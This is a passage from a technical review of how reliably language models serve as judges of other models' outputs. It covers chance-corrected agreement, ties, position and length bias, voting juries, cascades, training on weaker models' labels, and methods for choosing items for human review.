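Norman and colleagues' main claim is that raw agreement overstates performance on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched 84.9% of the human labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. These two figures cover different items, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them, with "first", "second" and "tie" as three labels.

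The arithmetic supports this reading. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With chance agreement of about a third, the paper's figure and the rate for three equally common labels, it would give 0.77. For kappa to be 0.51 at that chance rate, the judge must have matched about 67% of all the labels, including ties.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reported a similar result on the same benchmark. GPT-4 matched people on 66% of first-turn comparisons when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded.

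When both figures include ties, raw agreement is about 16 to 21 points above kappa for the 21 judges. The rest of the reported gap of 34 to 41 points, roughly half, comes from dropping ties from only one of the figures. The reported gap is correctly subtracted, but it doesn't measure how much chance inflates raw agreement.

On the other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is close to the judges' error rate. With two equally common labels and no ties, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the gap equals the error rate. The judges were wrong on an average of 21% of JudgeBench items and 9% of RewardBench items, and the average gaps were 24 and 10 points. The gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges make fewer mistakes there.

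Ties lower kappa so much because judges seldom call them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie. Suppose people call 25 of 100 comparisons a tie and a judge never does. If the judge picks the right winner in 85% of the other 75, it matches about 64 of the 100 human labels, and its kappa is 0.42. A 25% share of ties is realistic. In the original first-turn data, at least one of two human raters called a tie in about a third of cases, so between 17% and 34% of individual votes were ties.

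Whether to count ties depends on the purpose. Developers can leave them out if they only want to know which of two models people prefer, and kappa for these judges would then be about 0.6 to 0.7. They need to count ties if they want to know whether two models are equally good, because a judge that rarely calls a tie will usually pick a winner even between equal models.

### Changing only the size of the judge

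*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four Qwen3 judges, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on four datasets. This comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing price tiers does. LLMBar, an adversarial test, pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that doesn't but often looks better. PandaLM and Chatbot Arena record which of two answers people preferred, and Judge's Verdict has people grade single answers on three levels.

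| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also gave a gain on Chatbot Arena. These were the only gains from one model size to the next that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On PandaLM, the smallest judge did as well as the largest.

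Size may still matter above 4 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tested only the differences between neighbouring sizes, so they could have missed a gain spread over two steps. On LLMBar, the 32-billion-parameter judge was 6 points more accurate than the 4-billion one, a difference they did not test. Still, the best judge on every dataset came from outside the Qwen3 family, and on LLMBar it was 22 points ahead of the largest Qwen3 model.

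A newer version of a judge is not reliably better either. Yang and colleagues also compared four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on the paired datasets. Each release was within 2.2 points of the one before it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found steadier gains with size when Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters received the same additional training to act as judges. Accuracy rose with size on several benchmarks. Among judges that wrote out their verdicts, larger ones were also less swayed by superficial features of an answer, but this was not true of judges that only produced a score. Training models of every size for the task may remove some of the differences in format and instructions that obscure the effect of size in released models.

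### Position and length

The two superficial features studied most are an answer's position and its length. Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second. Testers measure it by swapping the answers and counting how often the verdict changes. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of their quality.

In the audit by Norman and colleagues, cheaper models usually changed their verdicts more often when the order changed.

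| Judge | Verdicts that change with the order, MT-Bench | Same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Most of these judges were more sensitive to answer order on JudgeBench, probably because order affects a judge's choice more when it can't identify the correct answer.

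Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on LLMBar. Swapping the answers changed 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those by the MiniMax judges. When they padded an answer with harmless filler, their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. The stronger judges were less biased, but they belong to a different model family, so we can't tell from this comparison whether their larger size is the reason.

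Across their eight main judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with how often a judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped. Part of this correlation is built in, because a judge that changes its verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%.

The order of two answers affects a judge's verdict most when they are about equally good. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, so the right verdict was always a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B chose the answer in the same position both times for 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5 14B did this for 32 pairs and chose the same answer both times for another 27. Qwen2.5 32B chose the same position both times for only 5 pairs and called a tie in at least one order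 for the other 55.

When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the Llama judge picked it 61% of the time, and the two Qwen judges picked it 100% and 94% of the time. When one answer met five more, all three judges picked it every time. A small judge may therefore be adequate for comparing a good model with a bad one but not for comparing two similar models. Size may not be the only cause of the difference between the judges, because the Llama judge also comes from a different model family.

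The 2023 MT-Bench paper found that model judges often changed their verdict when the order of two similar answers was swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, and an early Claude model did so for 24%. Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

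A judge with little position bias on one benchmark may have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little overall preference for either position on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries, Haiku chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second in both orders for 68 pairs and the first for 38.

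The evidence on verbosity bias conflicts. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and suggest that verbosity bias is now a minor concern. However, they used existing answers, which vary in quality as well as length, so other differences between the answers could hide a real preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) deliberately lengthened answers and found that three of its five judges preferred the longer version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its scale. A Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Lengthening answers without changing their content is the better test, and the results suggest that verbosity bias has not disappeared.

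### Repeatable but wrong

High repeatability doesn't guarantee validity, or correct verdicts, because repeating a judge's verdicts reveals its random errors but not its systematic ones. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time, but it would be wrong half the time if the better answer came first in half the pairs.

Qwen 3 8B comes close to this in the audit by Norman and colleagues. Its repeated verdicts on MT-Bench had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges they tested for repeatability. But swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench, where its kappa of 0.29 was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable, with an alpha of 0.988. Swapping the answers changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22% on JudgeBench.

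Norman and colleagues also report the highest position bias for these two judges, at 0.192 and 0.125, where position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer. Those values seem too high. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that consistently prefers the same answer picks each position once, and only verdicts that change with the order can move the share away from 0.5. Without ties, the bias can be at most half the rate of changed verdicts, or about 0.095 for Qwen. Norman and colleagues may have counted ties as verdicts against the first answer. The rates of changed verdicts alone show that both judges depend on order.

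Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found an even wider gap between repeatability and validity in two small judges that run on a user's own computer. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
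| Average difference from human score | +23 points | +10 points |

Llama was more repeatable than the other judge but less accurate. Its scores rarely changed between runs, so averaging more runs would not have brought them closer to the human scores. Subtracting 23 points from each score would remove Llama's average leniency but leave its correlation with the human scores at 0.28.

Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these results, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. That is unusually high for open-ended answers, including writing, and suggests that the raters may have followed a very strict scheme that the judges' rubric did not capture. The answers also all came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, far weaker than the models that judges normally grade.

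The judges' correlation with human scores varied by subject. On mathematics, it was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, although the two judges are almost the same size. On factual questions, it was 0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen.

### Judging counterspeech and harmful answers

Larger models tend to agree with people more often than smaller ones when judging whether a reply is suitable or harmful, but agreement can be low at every size. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* tested six pairs of small and large open models on replies that challenge hateful posts. Experts had rated the replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability.

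When judges compared two replies to the same post, the larger model had the higher kappa in 46 of 72 tests. When the replies were to different posts, the larger model did in 59 of 72. When judges scored one reply at a time, the larger model did better in 32 tests and worse in 20, a difference that could be due to chance. In the same-post comparisons, Qwen 2.5 72B beat the 7B version in all 12 tests, but Mistral 7B beat Mistral 22B in 10 of 12.

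The highest kappa in any direct comparison was only 0.25, for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Ties may again explain much of this low agreement. The study created its reference labels by comparing the experts' scores for the two replies, and half of the same-post pairs had equal scores for coherence. A judge that never called a tie would have a kappa of only about 0.33, even if it picked the right winner in every pair that was not a tie. When the same model scored each reply separately, so that equal scores produced ties, its kappa rose to 0.35.

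Ties can't explain every failure. On suitability, no judge did better than chance in the same-post comparisons, yet kappa between pairs of models reached up to 0.75. The models seem to have used a shared standard of suitability that differed from the experts'. When scoring replies one at a time, several judges, even the 104-billion-parameter Command R+, also gave nearly every reply the lowest possible score, so their scores did little to distinguish good replies from bad.

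In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave three models of about 7 billion parameters the same 984 prompts, chosen as likely to produce harmful answers. Pairs of students rated how harmful each answer was compared with the other two, and three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, did the same.

Rank-biased overlap measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values when raters ranked the same answers as most harmful. It does not correct for chance, so its values are useful mainly for comparison with each other. Overlap was 0.53 to 0.60 between the large models and the students, and 0.70 to 0.79 among the large models. On 85 prompts that two experts also rated, the students' overlap with the experts was 0.66, compared with 0.44 to 0.57 for the models.

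All three large models labeled fewer answers harmful than people did. The difference was smallest for one small model's answers, of which people marked 61% as harmful and Claude marked 56%. A developer relying on any of these judges would therefore have underestimated how often the small models produced harmful text. Sachdeva and Boudol, however, found that models flagged hateful comments more readily than the median person did. The direction of the error therefore has to be measured for each task. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may use a different threshold.

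### How human disagreement limits an audit

People often disagree about which answer is better, so a judge can't match all of them. In the original MT-Bench data, two people agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded. With ties included and chance agreement taken as one third, kappa between two people is about 0.44. If people differ only through random errors, a judge that made no errors would reach a kappa of about 0.67 with any one of them, which is the square root of the kappa between two people.

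This helps explain why MT-Bench separates the 21 judges so poorly. A perfect judge would score only slightly higher than a decent one on the benchmark, and the judges' tendency to avoid ties accounts for part of that gap. JudgeBench has verified answers, so human disagreement doesn't limit scores in the same way, and the best judges were right on 96% of its items.

Yang and colleagues estimated the human limit for two of their datasets by measuring how well each person agreed with the others. On PandaLM, people reached a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, so judges still have room to improve. On Judge's Verdict, people reached 0.56 and the best judge 0.62. The second result could mean that the judge predicts other people's choices better than a typical person does, but it does not show that the judge's grades are more correct.

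A judge can also look better than people if it is compared with their majority label while they are compared with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels, each person labels 80% of items correctly, and errors are independent. Two people then agree on 68% of items. The majority label of three people is correct on 89.6%, so a judge that is also correct on 80% will match it on 74%. The judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other, although it is exactly as accurate as one person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this problem in studies of judges for software tasks, where comparison with a pooled label often made judges appear to equal or surpass people. A fair comparison measures the judge and one more person against the same majority label.

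*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) measured how well Llama 3.3 70B and a second expert each agreed with a first expert's labels for whether a model kept or changed its claim when a user disagreed. Kappa was 0.52 for Llama and 0.54 for the second expert. On this evidence, the judge is about as good a substitute for the first expert as the second expert is. But with agreement that low, the labels may need clearer definitions before anyone can tell whether a better judge would help.

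Researchers can reduce the effect of human disagreement by looking only at items on which people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a judge's agreement score was 0.93 when it gave a two-way label but 0.63 when it used a graded scale. Disagreement among the raters can't explain the lower score. The judge may have recognized which replies were good but drawn the boundaries between grades in different places than the raters did.

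A judge's measured agreement with humans can also depend on which people rated the items. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A judge 64 times as large did not close the gap. Random noise was not the cause, because the crowdworkers' average scores were reliable. The experts' scores predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did. The two panels apparently valued different things in a summary, so no increase in the judge's size could make it agree closely with both.

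## Juries, cascades and training on another model's labels

No judge in these audits was right every time, so developers often combine models and hope that one will correct another's mistakes. In a jury, several judges vote, or one judge votes several times. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes the items it labels with low confidence to a more expensive one. A developer can also train one model on another's labels. Each method relies on items that one model gets right and another gets wrong, so it helps less when the models make the same errors.

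### Votes by judges that share errors

Suppose three judges choose between two labels and each is right on 70% of items. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of items. Yang and colleagues use a formula that also covers shared errors by giving each item its own probability q that a judge will label it correctly. If q is 0.7 for every item, the errors are independent. If q is 1 for 70% of items and 0 for the rest, the judges are always right or wrong together, and a majority vote is still right on only 70% of items.

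The formula assumes that q follows a beta distribution with parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. The chance that exactly m of K judges are right is then

P(m) = C(K, m) × B(α + m, β + K − m) / B(α, β),

where C(K, m) counts the ways to pick m judges out of K, and B is the beta function. Adding up P(m) for every m above K/2 gives the jury's accuracy.

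For three judges, the sum simplifies to three times the average of q² minus twice the average of q³. With p and ρ both at 0.7, these averages are 0.6370 and 0.6033, so the jury is right on 70.4% of items. Adding judges without limit would raise this only to about 71%, whereas a jury of independent judges would approach 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested juries that each consisted of repeated runs of one judge, at a temperature of 0.7 so that the runs could differ. On LLMBar, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between runs of the same Qwen3 judge. One run of Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of items, a vote of three runs on 47.5%, and a vote of five on 48.2%. Voting shouldn't help a judge that is right less than half the time, so this rise of eight items out of 419 is probably noise. The MiniMax judges varied more between runs, but their errors still correlated at 0.66 to 0.71, about the same as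 in the worked example.

Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The beta-binomial formula missed by 0.8 and 0.4. The team estimated ρ from the same votes, so the formula fits these juries well but has not yet been tested on new ones.

Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would be if their errors were independent. A mixed jury can even do worse than its best member, because two weak judges can outvote a strong one. Compared with the best judge alone, a majority vote of three gains the items that only the best judge gets wrong and loses the items that only the best judge gets right. With independent errors, adding two judges with 80% accuracy to one with 90% would gain 0.1 × 0.64 = 6.4% of items and lose 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.6%, for a jury accuracy of 92.8%. The gain shrinks if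 the weaker judges share the best judge's mistakes, and the loss grows if they share mistakes with each other.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. Kohli tested them on MNLI, RewardBench, SNLI (a sentence-inference task like MNLI) and AlphaNLI, where the model chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

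| Test | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing a jury with the best single judge slightly favours the single judge, because a developer would need reference labels to know which judge is best. Kohli points out that earlier results in favour of juries compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat.

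Kohli converts the average error correlation, φ, into a number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The beta-binomial formula fits this panel well too. With an average accuracy of 67.5% and a correlation of 0.391, it gives a jury accuracy of 71%, with all nine judges right on 29% of items and all nine wrong on 5%. The real figures were 72%, 29% and 5%.

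Some of the correlation comes from items that are hard or disputed for everyone. At least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. But even on those, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 for the two pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for all the others. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the jury's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the better judges closed less than 1% of the gap to independent voting on MNLI, and the best stable method closed at most 11% on any test.

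Judges can also debate instead of voting. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges exchange arguments on LLMBar for up to three rounds. Qwen3 4B paired with GLM-5.1 scored 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate may have done little more than persuade the weaker judge to adopt the stronger one's verdicts.

### When a cascade beats its large model

A cascade gives the large model's label to every item that the small model passes on. The cascade and the large model can therefore differ only on items that the small model keeps, and their accuracy differs only where exactly one of the two models is right:

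cascade's accuracy − large model's accuracy = share of items kept that only the small model gets right − share kept that only the large model gets right.

In the moderation example, only the small model is right on 20 of the 1,000 posts, and only the large model is right on 120. A perfect cascade would keep the small model's answer on all 20 and pass all 120 to the large model, reaching 92% accuracy against the large model's 90%. A more realistic cascade might keep the small model's answer on 600 posts, including 12 of the 20 and 10 of the 120, and reach 90.2%. If the models' errors were independent, only the small model would be right on 80 posts, and a cascade could gain up to 8 points instead of 2.

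Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give an equivalent formula that shows where a cascade's errors come from:

cascade error = (1 − d)e₁ + de₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁).

The small and large models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and d is the share of items the small model passes on to the large one. D is 1 for an item passed on and 0 for one kept. E₁ and E₂ are 1 where the small and large model, respectively, are wrong, and 0 otherwise. The first two terms give the error rate if the small model passed on items at random. The covariances measure how much each model's errors are concentrated among the items passed on.

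In the realistic cascade above, the small model passes 400 posts to the large model. Choosing those 400 at random would give an error rate of 16%. If they include 160 of the small model's 200 errors, the rate falls by 8 points. If they also include 58 of the large model's 100 errors, it rises by 1.8 points, to 9.8%. Passing on the posts where the small model is least confident is therefore less useful if the large model is wrong on the same posts.

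Zellinger and Thomson also compared cascades with a single model when each mistake is assigned a dollar cost. They used difficult mathematics questions, with Qwen3 235B as the large model, and tried three cheaper models as the first stage. When waiting time was assigned no cost, Qwen3 alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than about $0.10. The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was still better than Qwen3 alone when a mistake cost $10,000. Llama answered poorly on its own but was good at detecting its own errors. However, the test had only 250 questions, and Llama also graded every answer against the reference, which may have biased the results in its favour.

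### Cheap classifiers and language-model judges

A first stage that works differently from the large model might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this idea in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared two cheap classifiers, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with three lower-tier language-model judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The classifiers, called "decision models", return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

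Every judge made the same 5,003 decisions, each about whether or how well a text met one criterion in a rubric. The texts came from nine sets, including chemistry answers, health advice, essays by language learners and chatbot dialogues. Two sets had only yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven had mostly criteria scored on an ordinal scale, such as 1 to 5.

The classifiers performed well for their price. Jev made all the decisions for about six cents, while the three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Each classifier was compared with the three language models on nine sets, for a total of 27 comparisons. The language model was significantly more accurate than Jev in only four, and more accurate than Decider in five.

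The judges, Jev and the three language models, differed more in their designs than in their errors. The table shows agreement on the seven ordinal sets, measured with weighted kappa.

| Set | Between judges | Judges with human labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
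| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Topic-based chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Persona-based chat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Noisy labels may explain part of this, because on four sets the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. On the essays, however, the judges shared a much stricter threshold than the human raters, who gave the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the language models gave them in at most 4%.

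The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each ordinal set, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%. The researchers estimated this from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and correct label. For Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, against an expected 47.9%.

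Many of these "errors" are disputable. Of the 72 from sets with several raters, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. The health advice set is cleaner evidence, because the doctors who labelled it all agreed on the label for 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors. In that set, the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected.

The cascades had little to gain because the models often made the same errors. The largest improvement in the main test was on health advice, where Jev went first and passed some decisions to Gemini. Among the decisions that Jev kept, only Jev was right on 18 and only Gemini was right on 10. The cascade was therefore right on 331 of 406 decisions, compared with 323 for Gemini alone. This gain of 2.0 percentage points could be due to chance.

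That figure uses the confidence threshold that performed best on the test items. When the researchers chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and cascades that started with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. The researchers also ran the language models with more reasoning and with the whole rubric at once. No cascade with a lower-tier language model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points in any of these tests.

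Cascades that started with Decider gained at most 1.7 points because Decider was already the best single judge on six sets. On the essays, for example, the cascade that passed items from Decider to Gemini beat Gemini alone by 17.4 points, but Decider alone did better still.

The savings were much larger than the gains in accuracy. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev roughly matched the best language model for less than half its cost. On chemistry answers, it did so for 6.6% of the cost.

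### What a higher-tier judge changes

Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the test with a more expensive model from each vendor: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The accuracies below cover all nine sets.

| Vendor | Lower-tier accuracy | Higher-tier accuracy | Jev's errors repeated, lower tier | Jev's errors repeated, higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50.1% | 52.2% | 81 of 84 | 79 of 84 |
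| Google | 57.3% | 55.4% | 80 of 84 | 82 of 83 |
| DeepSeek | 51.0% | 54.3% | 81 of 84 | 77 of 84 |

The more expensive judges repeated Jev's most confident errors 94.8% of the time, almost as often as the cheaper judges did. For Decider's most confident errors, the rate fell a little more, from 86.5% with the cheaper judges to 79.8% with the more expensive ones, but was still far above the expected 47.8%.

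Only the OpenAI pair comes close to isolating the effect of size, because Google's and DeepSeek's higher-tier models are older than their lower-tier ones. Terra cost eight times as much as Luna and was 2.1 points more accurate, but most of that lead came from the essays. Without the essays, the lead was 0.5 points, which could be chance.

One cascade with a higher-tier judge as its second stage scored 52.8% on the set of assistant replies, where the higher-tier judges were weak. That was 3.7 points above the best single judge in that test, but below the 54.3% that the cheaper Gemini scored alone on the same items. A baseline that ignored the replies scored 60.0%. No cascade with a higher-tier judge beat the best single judge across both tiers by more than 1.7 points.

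### Where cascades gained more

Cascades can improve accuracy when the models make different mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five decision models, including Jev and Decider, on 9,852 items with five types of error. Its cascades used only decision models, with the most accurate one first. The cascades beat that model by 3.3 points on contradicted facts, 1.9 on invented facts and 2.0 on claims that conflict with a source text. They gained nothing on logical contradictions and only 0.7 points on failures to follow instructions.

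On these last two types, GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, was still clearly better than any cascade. On the other three, the cascades matched or beat it at 1% to 3% of its cost. The researchers used the test items to choose what share of items to pass on, but choosing it on separate items lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

The two models in the source-text cascade, Decider and Jev, had different error patterns. Decider missed 31.5% of the unsupported claims and raised false alarms on only 3.2% of sound responses. Jev missed 20.6% and raised false alarms on 14.4%. Passing Decider's least certain items to Jev, which flags more readily, has much the same effect as lowering Decider's own threshold for flagging. A single model with a better threshold might therefore achieve some of the 2-point gain.

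Majority votes by the same decision models were about a point more accurate on contradicted and invented facts, but less accurate on the other three types. A developer who wants a vote of three can get the same verdicts for less money by running the third model only when the first two disagree, which cut the cost by about half in this study.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

A large model trained on a smaller model's labels can become more accurate than the smaller model, even though the labels contain mistakes. Burns and colleagues called this weak-to-strong generalization. One explanation is that the labels draw out knowledge the large model already has. Goel and colleagues tested whether the large model also gains knowledge that only the smaller model has.

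The experiment paired each of four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three strong ones (7 to 9 billion), and tested the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Each weak model was first trained on correct labels for the task and then labelled new examples. The pair's similarity was measured with CAPA before the strong model was trained on the weak model's labels.

| Model | Average accuracy |
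|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong model gained more on tasks where it was less similar to the weak one, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models, because a strong model that starts out poor at a task has little in common with the trained weak model and a lot of room to improve. Controlling for that gap reduced the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The 180 training runs reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent experiments would.

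To see what the strong model had learned from the weak model's labels, Goel and colleagues compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. On items that the weak model got wrong and the copy got right, the strong model was right 71.9% of the time. On items that the weak model got right and the copy got wrong, the strong model was right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the weak model.

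That second effect is small overall. The copy was right on 86.3% of items, and the copy, the weak model or both were right on 89.2%, so only the weak model was right on about 2.9%. The strong model got 42.2% of those right, which adds about 1.2 points to its accuracy, compared with about 7.2 points from the items that only the copy got right. Some of the 1.2 points may also be due to chance, since retraining a model always changes some of its answers.

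Shared errors limit the benefit of training on another model's labels, because a teacher's wrong label reinforces a mistake the student would make anyway. If capable models are growing more alike, as the leaderboard survey by Goel and colleagues suggests, training one on another's labels will help less. The training experiment by Goel and colleagues used small models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how large the effect is now.

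### Disagreement as a signal for human review

People can't check every label, so a developer might ask them to check only the items on which models disagree. In the moderation example, reviewers would read 140 posts and correct 20 of the large model's 100 mistakes. Reading 140 posts at random would correct about 14. Checking disagreements is only slightly better than random checking for finding the large model's mistakes, although it would find 120 of the small model's 200. If their errors were independent, the models would disagree on 260 posts, which would include 80 of the large model's 100 mistakes.

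A bigger panel catches more errors because a single dissenting judge is enough to flag an item. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Their majority vote was wrong on 9.1% of those items and 36.9% of the other 681. Checking every disputed item would therefore find about 90% of the jury's errors, but reviewers would have to read 68% of the items. On the remaining 29 errors, all nine judges chose the same wrong label, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent.

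Low confidence is another common signal for review, and it misses many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. In Liu and colleagues' study, 69% of GPT-6 Sol's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe a method for finding errors that most judges agree on. It needs each judge's probabilities but no reference labels. It works best when the judges are also given altered versions of each item, such as one with the answers swapped or one with a stricter rubric. A statistical model separates the panel's preference on an item from each judge's general leaning and from the effect of each alteration.

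The method, called SCUR, looks for three warning signs:

- The panel's pooled preference is close to even.
- A judge's probability is uncertain or differs from what the other judges' answers predict.
- The verdict is sensitive to the swapped order or changed rubric.

It converts each sign into a percentile, z, by comparing the item with others, and combines the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

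In one case, four of five judges chose the wrong answer. The item's percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which give a risk of 0.955, so the method would send it to a person despite the 80% agreement. In another, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but the item was extremely sensitive to changes in how it was presented to the judges, and its risk was 0.967.

Across five benchmarks, SCUR's average AUC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones was 0.702, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler measure. The panels were wrong on 27% of items on average. They were wrong on 14.7% of items in the half that SCUR rated safest, compared with 17.4% in the half that the simpler measure rated safest. SCUR also had the highest average AUC on all five benchmarks when Ba and colleagues looked only at items on which at least 80% of judges agreed. Two of the benchmarks had only 40 and 83 test items,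 so their results are uncertain.

SCUR can detect a shared error only if the judges still show some sign of doubt. If every judge confidently prefers the same wrong answer and sticks with it when the order and rubric change, all three percentiles will be low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share a bias.

To find such errors, people also have to check some items on which the models agree. In the moderation example, a random sample of 200 of the 860 agreed posts would contain about 19 shared mistakes.

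## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

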